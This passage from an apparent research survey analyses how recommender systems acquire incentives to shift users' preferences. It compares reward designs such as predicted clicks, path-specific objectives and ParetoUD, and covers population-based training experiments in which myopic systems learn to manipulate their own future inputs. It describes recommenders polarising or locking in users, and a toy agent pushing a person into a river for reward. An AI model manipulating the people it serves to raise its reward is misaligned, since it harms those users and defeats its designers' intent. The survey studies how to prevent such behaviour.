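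That conclusion depends on the assumption that every item has length 1, which makes every taste worth the same to the platform once it has formed. This excludes the case that worries Russell and Carroll, in which some preferences are easier or more profitable to satisfy than others. Suppose instead that item A earns 1.5 clicks per unit of affinity and item B earns 1. The user's affinity is 0.5 for A and 0.87 for B, and the two items lie on opposite sides of her present taste. A myopic recommender shows B, which earns 0.87 against 0.75, and she grows steadily less interested in A. With η = 0.1, always showing A overtakes always showing B in total clicks at the eighth step. A planner with a longer horizon than that has a reason to move her towards A.

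Dean and Morgenstern also ask how a recommender could leave a user's preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to her preferences fails unless the match is exact, because her distance from the starting point, summed over time, grows in proportion to time. A mixture of items can work. If two items lie at equal angles on either side of her and the system picks between them at random, their pulls cancel on average. They prove that, given a rich enough set of items and known initial preferences, a suitable mixture keeps her close to her starting point with high probability. The proof requires her sensitivity to decline over time, roughly as 1/*t*, since with constant sensitivity her preferences keep fluctuating. If the two items each have an affinity of 0.87, the mixture yields about 0.13 less engagement per step than letting her drift all the way to one of them, so a recommender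 that maximises engagement would not use it unless its objective also required keeping her preferences stable.

Disliked content repels the user in this model, as it does in the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Liked content also attracts her here, but in their simulation it leaves her tastes unchanged, so a recommender there can make her more partisan only by showing her content she dislikes. This is largely why planning has a distinctive role in their model. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations use another rule, under which users in effect choose their next preferences. Determining which rule is most accurate requires data about people.

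### Tastes built from past choices

Economists and computer scientists also study *adaptive preferences*, which depend on what a person has consumed in the past. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022), Agarwal and Brown represent this history as a memory vector, which records the share of past choices that went to each of *n* items. A preference function for each item turns the memory into a score. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of *k* items, and the user is more likely to pick those with higher scores. Her choice then updates the memory. Depending on the functions, choosing jazz might raise or lower the score of jazz, or raise the score of blues.

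A planner gains by moving such a user's memory to wherever the items with the highest rewards also score highly. That location depends on functions the recommender does not know at the start, so there is no general direction in which the planner gains by shifting her. To learn about these functions, the algorithm that Agarwal and Brown propose first steers the user's memory to a chosen point, records what she picks there, steers her back to an even mixture of items and repeats this for each point on a list. Each move takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error makes each move about eight times as long. The algorithm then optimises within a constraint that keeps her consumption diverse.

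The break-even calculation leaves out this reason to shift users, because the recommender gains information, not clicks from the changed taste. A myopic recommender would not run such experiments, although every choice it prompts still enters the memory.

How long the shift lasts depends on how much weight past choices get. If they all count equally, the next choice moves a user with 1,000 past choices by only about a thousandth, so established users are slow to change. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), older choices count for less. Users then remain easy to move however long their history, but a shift fades unless their later choices renew it.

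### Users who steer the recommender

All these users respond to the current item without considering the next one. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) says most real users probably do the same, choosing what they prefer from the current options, with some noise. But it adds that a user may form a mental model of the recommender and choose items partly to influence later recommendations.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a listener who plays a song for 50 seconds. Pressing "like" or "dislike" afterward doesn't affect how much she enjoys it, but may change the songs she hears next. In the model, she chooses a strategy in advance based on her beliefs about the algorithm, which may be wrong. She may put up with worse songs for a while to get better ones later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) proves that, on a simple platform that sorts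 people into types such as comedy lovers and horror lovers, a strategic user can do better than one who always responds by immediate taste. It also proves that when users are strategic, a platform that fits a richer class of user models can end up with a lower payoff.

Strategic behaviour weakens the link between clicks and tastes that the other models rely on. A reader who stops clicking on celebrity gossip may have lost interest in it, or may like it as much as before but want the feed to stop showing it.

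In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. The user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. Item *a* holds everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more value from item *b*. For example, a person at work may want calm music but listen for longer to songs by a favourite singer. The algorithm maximises engagement time and infers each user's type from what she engages with.

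A user who refuses the singer's song gives up its reward *r*(*a*) now and gains *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*) at each later step, once the algorithm has learned her type. The break-even formula is the same as the recommender's, *c*/(*c* + *g*), with *c* = *r*(*a*) and *g* = *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*). Shirali's condition for refusing to be worthwhile is therefore that her discount factor γ exceeds *r*(*a*)/*r*(*b*). He states it as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), longer than *r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)). If calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer is worth 4.5, she has to look more than 10. A user with a shorter horizon engages fully with the tempting item, and the algorithm keeps showing it.

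The condition applies when users who want the tempting item dominate the platform's audience. If enough people share her wishes, the algorithm offers calm music from the start, and she has nothing to give up. A button that lets her signal disinterest for a small penalty also helps. With rewards of 5 and 4, a penalty of 0.5 and a singer who holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the button lowers the critical horizon from 5 steps to 3.5.

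In Shirali's model, users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, so a recommender that plans ahead cannot gain by changing them. A more far-sighted algorithm can even be easier for users to steer, because a slight reluctance to engage has a larger effect when the algorithm also counts the engagement lost at later steps. The platform does benefit when users are impatient, but the model gives it no way to make them more impatient. Shirali also assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies, which makes steering look easier than it probably is.

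*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users whose opinions can drift but who care about keeping their original ones. It compares users who keep clicking at a fixed rate with users who click less and less. Those who keep clicking continue to enjoy the content, but their opinions settle some distance from where they began. Those who cut back eventually get no enjoyment from the platform, but they drift less because the recommendations no longer influence them directly. Users who care enough about their original opinion are better off in the long run if they cut back.

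If people use a recommender less because their opinions are drifting, each push reduces its future clicks. A recommender that plans far enough ahead then has a reason to leave their opinions alone, just as it had a reason to avoid clickbait. If people cut back on a fixed schedule whatever it shows them, it has no such reason, and their cutting back only leaves it fewer clicks to make up for what it lost by shifting their opinions.

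## Proofs about the choice of reward

Several proposals remove or disable the arrow from a user's opinions to the reward, which is the part of the tampering path that designers control. Each makes the recommender ignore part of what happens to its users, and the drawbacks depend on which part it ignores.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues make this change in their own diagram of posts, opinions and clicks. They train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user really does. Two arrows now lead into the reward:

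- model of opinions → predicted clicks
- posts → predicted clicks

Posts still influence the user's opinions, and those opinions still affect real clicks, but real clicks no longer count as reward. No directed path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the utility node, so the path theorem rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, whatever numerical values the model uses. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still earns more reward by choosing posts that suit the user.

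A recommender rewarded for real clicks shows commentary to the reader who acquires a strong taste for it, and gets 8 clicks per batch. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks shows her local news instead, because a model of the moderate reader predicts 5 clicks for local news and 2 for commentary. The platform loses 3 of its 8 clicks. The reader who liked commentary from the start still gets it, because the model correctly predicts 6 clicks for commentary and 5 for local news. She still becomes partisan, even though the new reward removes the recommender's incentive to change her.

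The proof's weak point is that it does not depend on where the predictions come from. Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. Suppose engineers instead fit the model to a log of whole batches. Moderate readers in the log who received commentary clicked on 8 articles, because the batch had made them partisan. The model therefore predicts 8 clicks, the recommender chooses commentary, and the next moderate reader becomes partisan too. The diagram is the same, and the formal test still detects no incentive, because the prediction would still be 8 if this reader's opinion were forced to stay moderate. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

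### A dependence that the diagram misses

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can expose this problem. It uses a mechanised causal graph, in which each variable has a second node, its *mechanism*, representing the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule would change the second.

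The paper's introductory example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If an experimenter usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start going left. The paper therefore draws an arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the mechanism of the mouse's decision. A rock that happens to block a pipe has no such arrow, because it would stay there even if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed.

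Kenton and colleagues apply the method to the predicted-clicks design and find a path from the rule by which the human's opinions change, through the mechanism of the reward, to the recommender's policy. The recommender's choice of what to show people therefore depends on how their opinions change, although no path in the ordinary diagram runs through their opinions to the reward. This can happen when the log records whole batches. If commentary stopped making readers partisan, new logs would record 2 clicks on it instead of 8. The refitted model would predict 2, and a recommender trained on those predictions would switch to local news.

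The paper proposes this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison between policies trained with and without changeable users, the test can wrongly flag a system that merely adjusts to changes it had no reason to cause. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy usually does not adapt once frozen, so by their definition the agent is the whole training process. An audit of the finished recommender alone would therefore miss this adaptation, which happens when engineers collect data and refit the model.

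### The price of a fixed model

Meeting the condition brings the opposite problem. As Kasirzadeh and Evans object, a fixed model of the user goes out of date. The safeguard that stops the recommender from profiting by changing a user's politics also stops it from adjusting when the user gets bored. The reader in the earlier example clicks on a local story with probability 0.5, or 0.3 if the previous story was also local, and on sport with probability 0.4. A model that scores each article as if she saw it on its own always gives local news 0.5. Over 30 articles, the recommender therefore shows only local news and gets 0.5 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.2 clicks on average, whereas alternating local news with sport would get 13.5.

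Refitting the model from time to time would help with boredom, but it can bring back the path. If training counts reward earned after a refit, then today's posts can raise it by changing the user on whom engineers will base the next model:

posts → influenced opinions → refitted model → later predicted clicks

A recommender trained only on the reward up to the next refit has no such path. Even so, each refit takes the user as changed by the last round of posts as its new baseline, so side effects accumulate from one model to the next.

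### Cutting the route through the user

Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen user model as one case of a more general method. They split the state of an MDP into a robust part, *S*, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part, *Z*, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. In a recommender, *S* might include the click record and *Z* the user's preferences.

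The paper lists several reasons why designers may be unable or unwilling to write a reward for a state. The possible values may have no ethical ranking, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The system may be able to disable whatever enforces the reward. The law may forbid acting on the state, as it forbids manipulating the price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

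The method borrows an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in 2001 defined the effect of an action along chosen paths only. To calculate it, one compares an action *a* with a default action *ā* and lets the difference spread along some arrows of a causal diagram while the others carry what they would have carried under the default. For a recommender, the arrows to cut are those that lead from its recommendations and the click record to the user's later preferences. The score of a recommendation is then, apart from a constant that is the same for every choice,

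*U*(*a*, π, *Z*(*ā*))

This is the total reward if the system takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values it would have taken under action *ā*. The paper calls this a path-specific objective. Cutting the arrows leaves no path from the recommendation to *Z*, so by the path theorem, no system that is optimal under this score has an instrumental control incentive on *Z*.

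The path-specific objective lets the app serve a taste the reader already has but gives it no reason to create one. In the news app with a horizon of five articles, always showing commentary gets 2.8 clicks and always showing local news gets 2.5. If the default is local news, the reader's chance of clicking on commentary stays at 0.2. Five commentary articles then have a path-specific score of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, less than the 2.5 for local news, so the app shows local news. If her friends have already got her interested in commentary, so that her chance of clicking on it is 0.6 under the default as well, commentary scores 3.0 and the app shows it.

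Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the same behaviour with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. To judge the results, the researchers also compute a corrected reward, hidden from the agents, that deducts 11 for pushing.

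| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, or the short one if it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The first two rows show the loss in this example, which is nine-tenths of the reward. The paper treats the flexibility in the last row as an advantage, since the person is in the river anyway. This flexibility is less reassuring in a recommender. Suppose the news app takes the reader's current taste as its baseline, but one article in 20 is commentary because the system explores at random. Each commentary article raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 0.2. After two of them, or 40 articles on average, her chance is 0.6,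 and from then on the app shows her only commentary. Nothing in this example lowers her taste for commentary again, so this eventually happens to every reader. Fixing the baseline at her taste on the first day would prevent this, but the app would then also ignore any interest she developed elsewhere.

### When removing the incentive is enough

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if such side effects don't harm it, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed the right way in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. They concede that an example can disprove stability but that one can hardly prove it. They also concede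 that the content a user finds most interesting might be the content that would radicalise them.

Their own experiment is unstable by design. It uses a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, neural networks recommend articles to a sample of users. A user who clicks becomes more loyal and so more likely to return, and users become more interested in whatever topics they are shown. Every 10 steps, a second training procedure copies the best-performing networks over the worst, which rewards networks for having shaped their users in earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that this second procedure uses, so that it treats preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust. They tried three baselines:

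- **Fixed state:** preferences stay as they were at the start.
- **Policy baseline:** preferences develop as they would if the system recommended articles at random.
- **State baseline:** each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained in every version, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. The more accurate a recommender is, the more often it shows people the same topic and the faster it changes their preferences. An earlier remedy from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, which moves each network to a different group of users at every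 step, slowed the drift at first but eventually caused more of it, because it made the networks more accurate. The small loss in accuracy is specific to this simulation, where serving existing tastes already works well. In the news app, the same kind of objective loses 0.3 of 2.8 clicks, and the loss grows with the horizon.

No experiment can measure these scores beyond a single step. Whether a reader clicks on an article today affects both the record that the app uses tomorrow and, because she reads the article if she clicks, her tastes. If she clicks but would not have done so under the default, the path-specific score needs the record to include the click and her tastes to develop as if she had not clicked, and no real reader can meet both conditions. The designers therefore have to calculate the score in a simulation of their users, or make further assumptions about them, which brings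 back the problem of knowing the user dynamics.

### The difficulty of a natural baseline

The path-specific score also depends on a baseline that someone has to choose. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of their three kinds, provided that designers can name a trustworthy policy and simulate its effects. The baseline must not depend on anything that the current recommendation affects, or the score will again include the path through the user. It also must not depend on the policy the system is learning, or the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. A platform therefore cannot define the baseline as the way its users develop under the recommender it is training.

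The choice of default feed changes what the recommender shows even in the news app. Suppose the designers score each article by the tastes the reader would have had by then under the default, which picks at random among local news, sport and commentary. A third of the articles in the random feed are commentary, so after five articles the simulated reader's expected chance of clicking on commentary is about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for local news. The recommender therefore shows local news five times and commentary from the sixth article onwards. The real reader has seen only local news, so she clicks on the sixth article with probability 0.2, and the articles after it give her the taste that the random feed would have given her. If the designers choose local news as the default, her simulated taste for commentary stays at 0.2 and the recommender never shows it to her.

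Neither default is obviously wrong, since a random feed favours no source and a local-news feed is what this reader would choose for herself. So even when the objective is meant to keep the system from deciding how people should change, whoever picks the baseline still makes that decision. Carroll and colleagues, who define influence relative to a policy of inaction, answer that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't help a designer choose between the two feeds. They also note that natural changes in preferences aren't necessarily good. A person may be drifting towards conspiracy theories on his own, and a system that scores its actions by the preferences he would have had anyway will recommend content that matches them.

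### Eight ways to score a changing person

All these proposals settle which version of the person judges a given step. Carroll and colleagues set out eight possible answers in their dynamic-reward MDPs and work out what a system would do under each in a few examples. In one, the system can turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would be unhappy and would no longer want to be one.

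The table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Who judges step *t* | Bob | Derek | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at step *t* | Exposed to conspiracy theories | Left alone | Protection from changes that raise later scores |
| Final | The person at the end | Exposed | Encouraged until the last step | The views of every earlier version |
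| Initial | The person at the start | Left alone | Encouraged | Room for the person to develop |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would be by step *t* if the system did nothing | Left alone | Encouraged | Improvement on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person at step *t*, but the system may not alter how he develops | Left alone | Left alone | All influence, including helpful influence |
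| Myopic | The person at step *t*, with no later step counted | Left alone | Encouraged | Planning |
| Privileged | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Neutrality between versions |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each compared with inaction | Left alone | Left alone | Any influence that one version would reject |

Final reward rests on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. Without a safeguard against influence, it is worse for Bob than real-time reward. Even with a horizon of one step, exposing him turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the step +100, while doing nothing produces a natural Bob who rates inaction +10. Real-time reward at least counts his first reaction of −100.

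Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid choosing an objective by adding the person's cognitive state to the ordinary state of an MDP and writing one reward function that depends on both. In their view, the most natural reading of such a function is real-time reward, with all its incentives, and any other reading requires the designer to decide whose judgement counts. They also prove that once someone has picked an objective, one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP whose state includes the whole history. Standard algorithms can then solve it in principle.

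### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Scoring by a user's initial preferences seems like an obvious way to prevent user tampering, because later changes in the user can't alter the scores. A recommender does roughly this when it is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user as they were at the start.

One defect is reward lock-in, Carroll and colleagues' term for a system keeping a person unnaturally attached to one set of preferences. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins. His initial preferences determine the scores, so the system keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories, as a myopic system would. If he recovered by chance, the system would push him back, because his initial preferences would still determine the scores. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may say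 he still wants to be one.

The paper's example from the cooking game Overcooked shows how a robot can gain an incentive to cause lock-in. A human and a robot make soup together, and each finished soup earns 25 points. The human also enjoys one of two jobs, putting onions in pots or delivering plates, and comes to like whichever job he does. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys onions gets up to 2 more points per soup than a player who enjoys plates. If he starts out enjoying only plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until he learns to like onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has an incentive to keep him away from onions, even when adding one would help finish the soup, because a single onion would change his taste and he would then deliver fewer of the plates he initially enjoyed.

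The second robot has this incentive because the player's taste affects what he does, and what he does affects the score. Fixing the judge leaves that path in place, but the path-specific objective removes it by holding the delicate state at its baseline when calculating both the player's later behaviour and the reward. The robot then has nothing to gain by guarding his taste. But because it plans for a player whose taste never changes, it will misjudge what the real player does next.

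Derek's case is different, since the system aims neither to preserve nor to alter his preferences. The ambitious Derek scores a life of poetry as the best outcome, so the assistant encourages him to become a poet. Becoming one makes him dislike it, and he then scores each further year as a poet at −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at +10 and both versions score any other year at 0. Ten years of poetry then total 100 under his initial scores and −100 under his later ones. Carroll and colleagues show that this gap can be arbitrarily large.

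Scoring by initial preferences thus pushes Derek away from those preferences. This does not contradict the path theorem, because the assistant earns its score from the poetry, and his change in preferences is a side effect that the scoring ignores. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same advice, because without the assistant Derek would have stayed ambitious. A recommender could do something similar if it kept filling a user's feed with a hobby she once said she wanted to take up, long after the hobby had begun to bore her.

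### Asking every version at once

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, an objective that allows some influence without deciding which version of a person is right. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version the person could become rates it at least as high as inaction, judging the whole course of events by that version's own fixed standards. Among these policies, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set is better for some version and at least as good for all the rest.

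For Bob, only inaction passes. Over three steps, his natural self gives inaction 30 points, and each exposure in place of inaction lowers that total by 110. The authors see this conservatism as the main drawback, because the system may do less as the versions disagree more. They suggest that if it may do nothing, that is a reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

Another example shows that ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks harmful. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The system can frighten him about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standards, his score rises from −1 to 0. By the standards of the frightened Charlie it is −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it. ParetoUD accepts frightening him because each version of Charlie prefers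 drinking two units to drinking one. Each version's level of worry is the same whichever amount he drinks, so neither comparison counts the change from calm to worried. Under real-time reward, the system compares −5 with −1 and leaves him alone.

The paper marks this outcome as hard to assess and describes ParetoUD as guaranteeing that no version of the person comes to harm. Charlie's case suggests that ParetoUD guarantees only that each version approves of the result by its own standards. The person may still feel worse than he would have if the system had done nothing.

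### Theorem or counterexamples?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too risk-averse, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They describe their examples as proofs that failure cases exist, meaning that each objective goes wrong in at least one imaginable setting. The proofs don't establish whether a different objective would also fail, how often any of the eight would fail on a real platform, or whether those failures would be serious.

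The examples also depend on the authors' judgement of which outcomes are bad, and the authors say readers may disagree. Their verdict on one objective, privileged reward, is milder than the summary implies. They see nothing wrong with it if the designer picks a version of the person that leads to good behaviour, but they think picking one is hard in complicated settings.

A defender of real-time reward could reject Bob's case. If the scores are right, two gains of 100 outweigh a loss of 100 and the 30 points from inaction, so the system ought to convert him. This defence assumes that scores can be added over time and that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Philosophers and economists have disputed both assumptions. The defender might instead say that the natural Bob should have objected more strongly as the horizon grew. But then the conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his own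 scores too, and nothing would settle the exchange.

One argument in the paper applies beyond the eight objectives. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she does, and she wishes the trainer would also nudge her when she is tired. Her scores and changes of state are identical to Bob's. Suppose the right thing is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Then no rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores can be right in both cases, because these are the same for both. The argument also covers any future objective that uses only this information, and it is the closest the paper comes to an impossibility theorem about objectives.

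The argument is valid, so any disagreement must be about its premises. One premise is the judgement about Diana. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that nudging her is paternalistic, and anyone who would leave both people alone can accept a single rule for both. The other premise is that the two problems share the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description of the people involved, though they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice.

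A reward function in their model can score what the system does, but it cannot directly score a change from one version of the person to another. Scoring such changes might well distinguish the two cases. If the natural Bob could say how much he minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the tired Diana how much she would like to become energetic, their numbers might no longer match, and Charlie could object to being frightened. The paper lists such preferences about one's own preferences as a possible extension. Even with them, someone would have to choose which version of the person judges the change, since the converted Bob may be glad of his conversion.

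## Simulations with other training methods and learned user models

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, which in their experiment aimed at long-run reward, to train a recommender on simulated readers whose reactions followed hand-written rules, and they inferred from the order of its recommendations that it had learned to polarise those readers. But engineers often intend a recommender to be short-sighted, and no platform knows the rules by which its users change. Other researchers have simulated training meant to be short-sighted, user models that a network learns from data, and chatbots that learn from their users' ratings.

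### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without any system acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve a system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learning algorithm if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from it otherwise. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

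Suppose engineers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some readers are hard to predict, accuracy rises when they leave, so there is an incentive to drive them away. A myopic algorithm's training doesn't account for how its recommendations affect who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden from it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the engineers keep the same performance measure. The system may still not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

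That last possibility makes experiments hard to interpret, since a system that does not change its users may have trained too little. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In each test, a system can improve its results in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it learns to change them.

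In one test, the system predicts two numbers that vary at random around 0, and its loss is the squared error. Without manipulation, the best prediction is 0 for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 gives an average loss of 2 per step, while repeatedly predicting just over 0.5 for the second number soon reduces the average loss to about 1.25. Predicting just over 0.5 corresponds to making a recommendation that gets fewer clicks now but makes the user more predictable later.

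The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5, so a planner with a discount factor above 0.5 would cooperate. Krueger and colleagues trained the system with a discount factor of 0, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation is the failure in this test because the system gives up reward now to improve its later situation.

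### Population-based training and context swapping

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel. After every *T* steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy's own training was still entirely myopic, but the selection step compared the copies on their results at the end of each interval, which depended partly on what each copy had done earlier in that interval. Copies that had happened to cooperate did better, so selection spread them.

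These populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 copies, and many of them failed the tests, especially large ones with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative copy, and short intervals give selection more chances to duplicate it.

Populations learned to cooperate even when *T* was 1, although selection then used only the current reward. The following example extends one from the paper's appendix by a few steps. Five learners do no training of their own, and selection acts after every step. All five cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection overwrites a cooperator with a copy of it. At the next step the overwritten learner also earns 0.5, because its own last move was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −0.5. At the third step both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace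 the defectors. After the fifth step all five learners cooperate again. Selection came to favor cooperation because a learner that cooperates now had usually cooperated before, so its current reward included the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

To test these two explanations separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with another outer procedure that adjusts the system to maximise its total reward over the last *T* steps. This produced cooperation only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time span were the cause.

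For the correlation between present and past moves, they used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no selection. The system ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and it still did so in runs of 50,000 steps. However, each run began as if the system had just cooperated, and with one planted memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this start, the system always learned to defect.

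Their remedy is context swapping, which trains the copies in parallel environments and moves every copy to a different environment at each step. A copy that gives up reward by cooperating then leaves the benefit to whichever copy arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to near the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where cooperation still made up to 20% of moves.

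The same reasoning applies when a platform chooses among recommenders. Suppose it runs several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. This selection can favour a recommender that has changed its users in ways that increase engagement, provided that each recommender serves the same users all month. If the platform reassigned users every day, the other recommenders would also gain engagement from those changes.

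### A news service with changing users

Krueger and colleagues then tried the same methods on the simulated news service that Farquhar and colleagues later adapted. A small neural network predicts what the current user will click on and draws the top article at random according to those predictions. A user type's loyalty then rises by 0.03 times its interest in that article. Its interest in the article's topic rises by 0.003, and its other interests shrink when a rescaling restores the original total. The researchers trained 20 networks at a time, with and without selection every 10 steps, and repeated this 20 times.

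With selection, the networks became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, nearly all users typically belonged to a single type.

Since accuracy alone speeds up drift in this simulation, the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, networks trained with selection changed their users less than the others, and above 60% they changed them more. The researchers conclude that only strong networks can pick up the incentive that selection reveals. This comparison is better evidence than the total drift, but accuracy partly results from drift, because a network can reach 60% either by predicting well or because its users have become easy to predict. Repeating the training on users who cannot change would separate these two causes.

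The results held as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers call the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality and stress that it was built so that users change. It can show only whether a training method makes the change faster or larger.

Context swapping did not work here. In ordinary training it mainly slowed learning, and with selection it had no significant effect on how far users drifted. Every environment in the unit tests requires the same behaviour, but each copy of the news service's user population develops differently, so a network moved to another copy serves users whose tastes it has not learned. A remedy that works in a two-move game may therefore fail when users differ.

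### Learning how users change from a log

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate how users change, using only the data a platform has, which are the slates it showed and the items people chose. They still needed simulated users, because checking an estimate of preferences requires knowing the true ones.

In their simulation, a user's preferences and each item of content are directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The user always picks something from the slate, and the chance that she picks a given item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by *e* to the power of β times its engagement, where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes.

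The simulated user's tastes change according to a theory of chosen preferences that the economist Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. She expects future slates to resemble the most common content in the current one, and she tends to adopt preferences that would make those slates enjoyable. But in judging the results, she gives a weight of 0.9 to how her present self would rate them and only 0.1 to how her new self would.

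Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a slate contains every kind of content in equal amounts, average engagement is about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°, because the higher β makes her choice less random. This is close to Russell's original claim that more predictable users are worth more to the system. The users start around 130°, 50° from the first peak and 140° from the second.

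The researchers generated a log of 10,000 10-step trajectories using a mixture of recommendation policies, then trained on 7,500 and kept the rest for testing. Their user model is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. It takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The log doesn't contain those preferences, so an assumed choice rule converts the distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the log.

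On the test data, the network's estimates were nearly as good as those of an exact calculation that used the true user dynamics. They remained good when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice rule, but got worse when the rule was more inaccurate. The network can also forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender by taking a slate from the new policy, drawing a simulated choice, adding both to the history and repeating.

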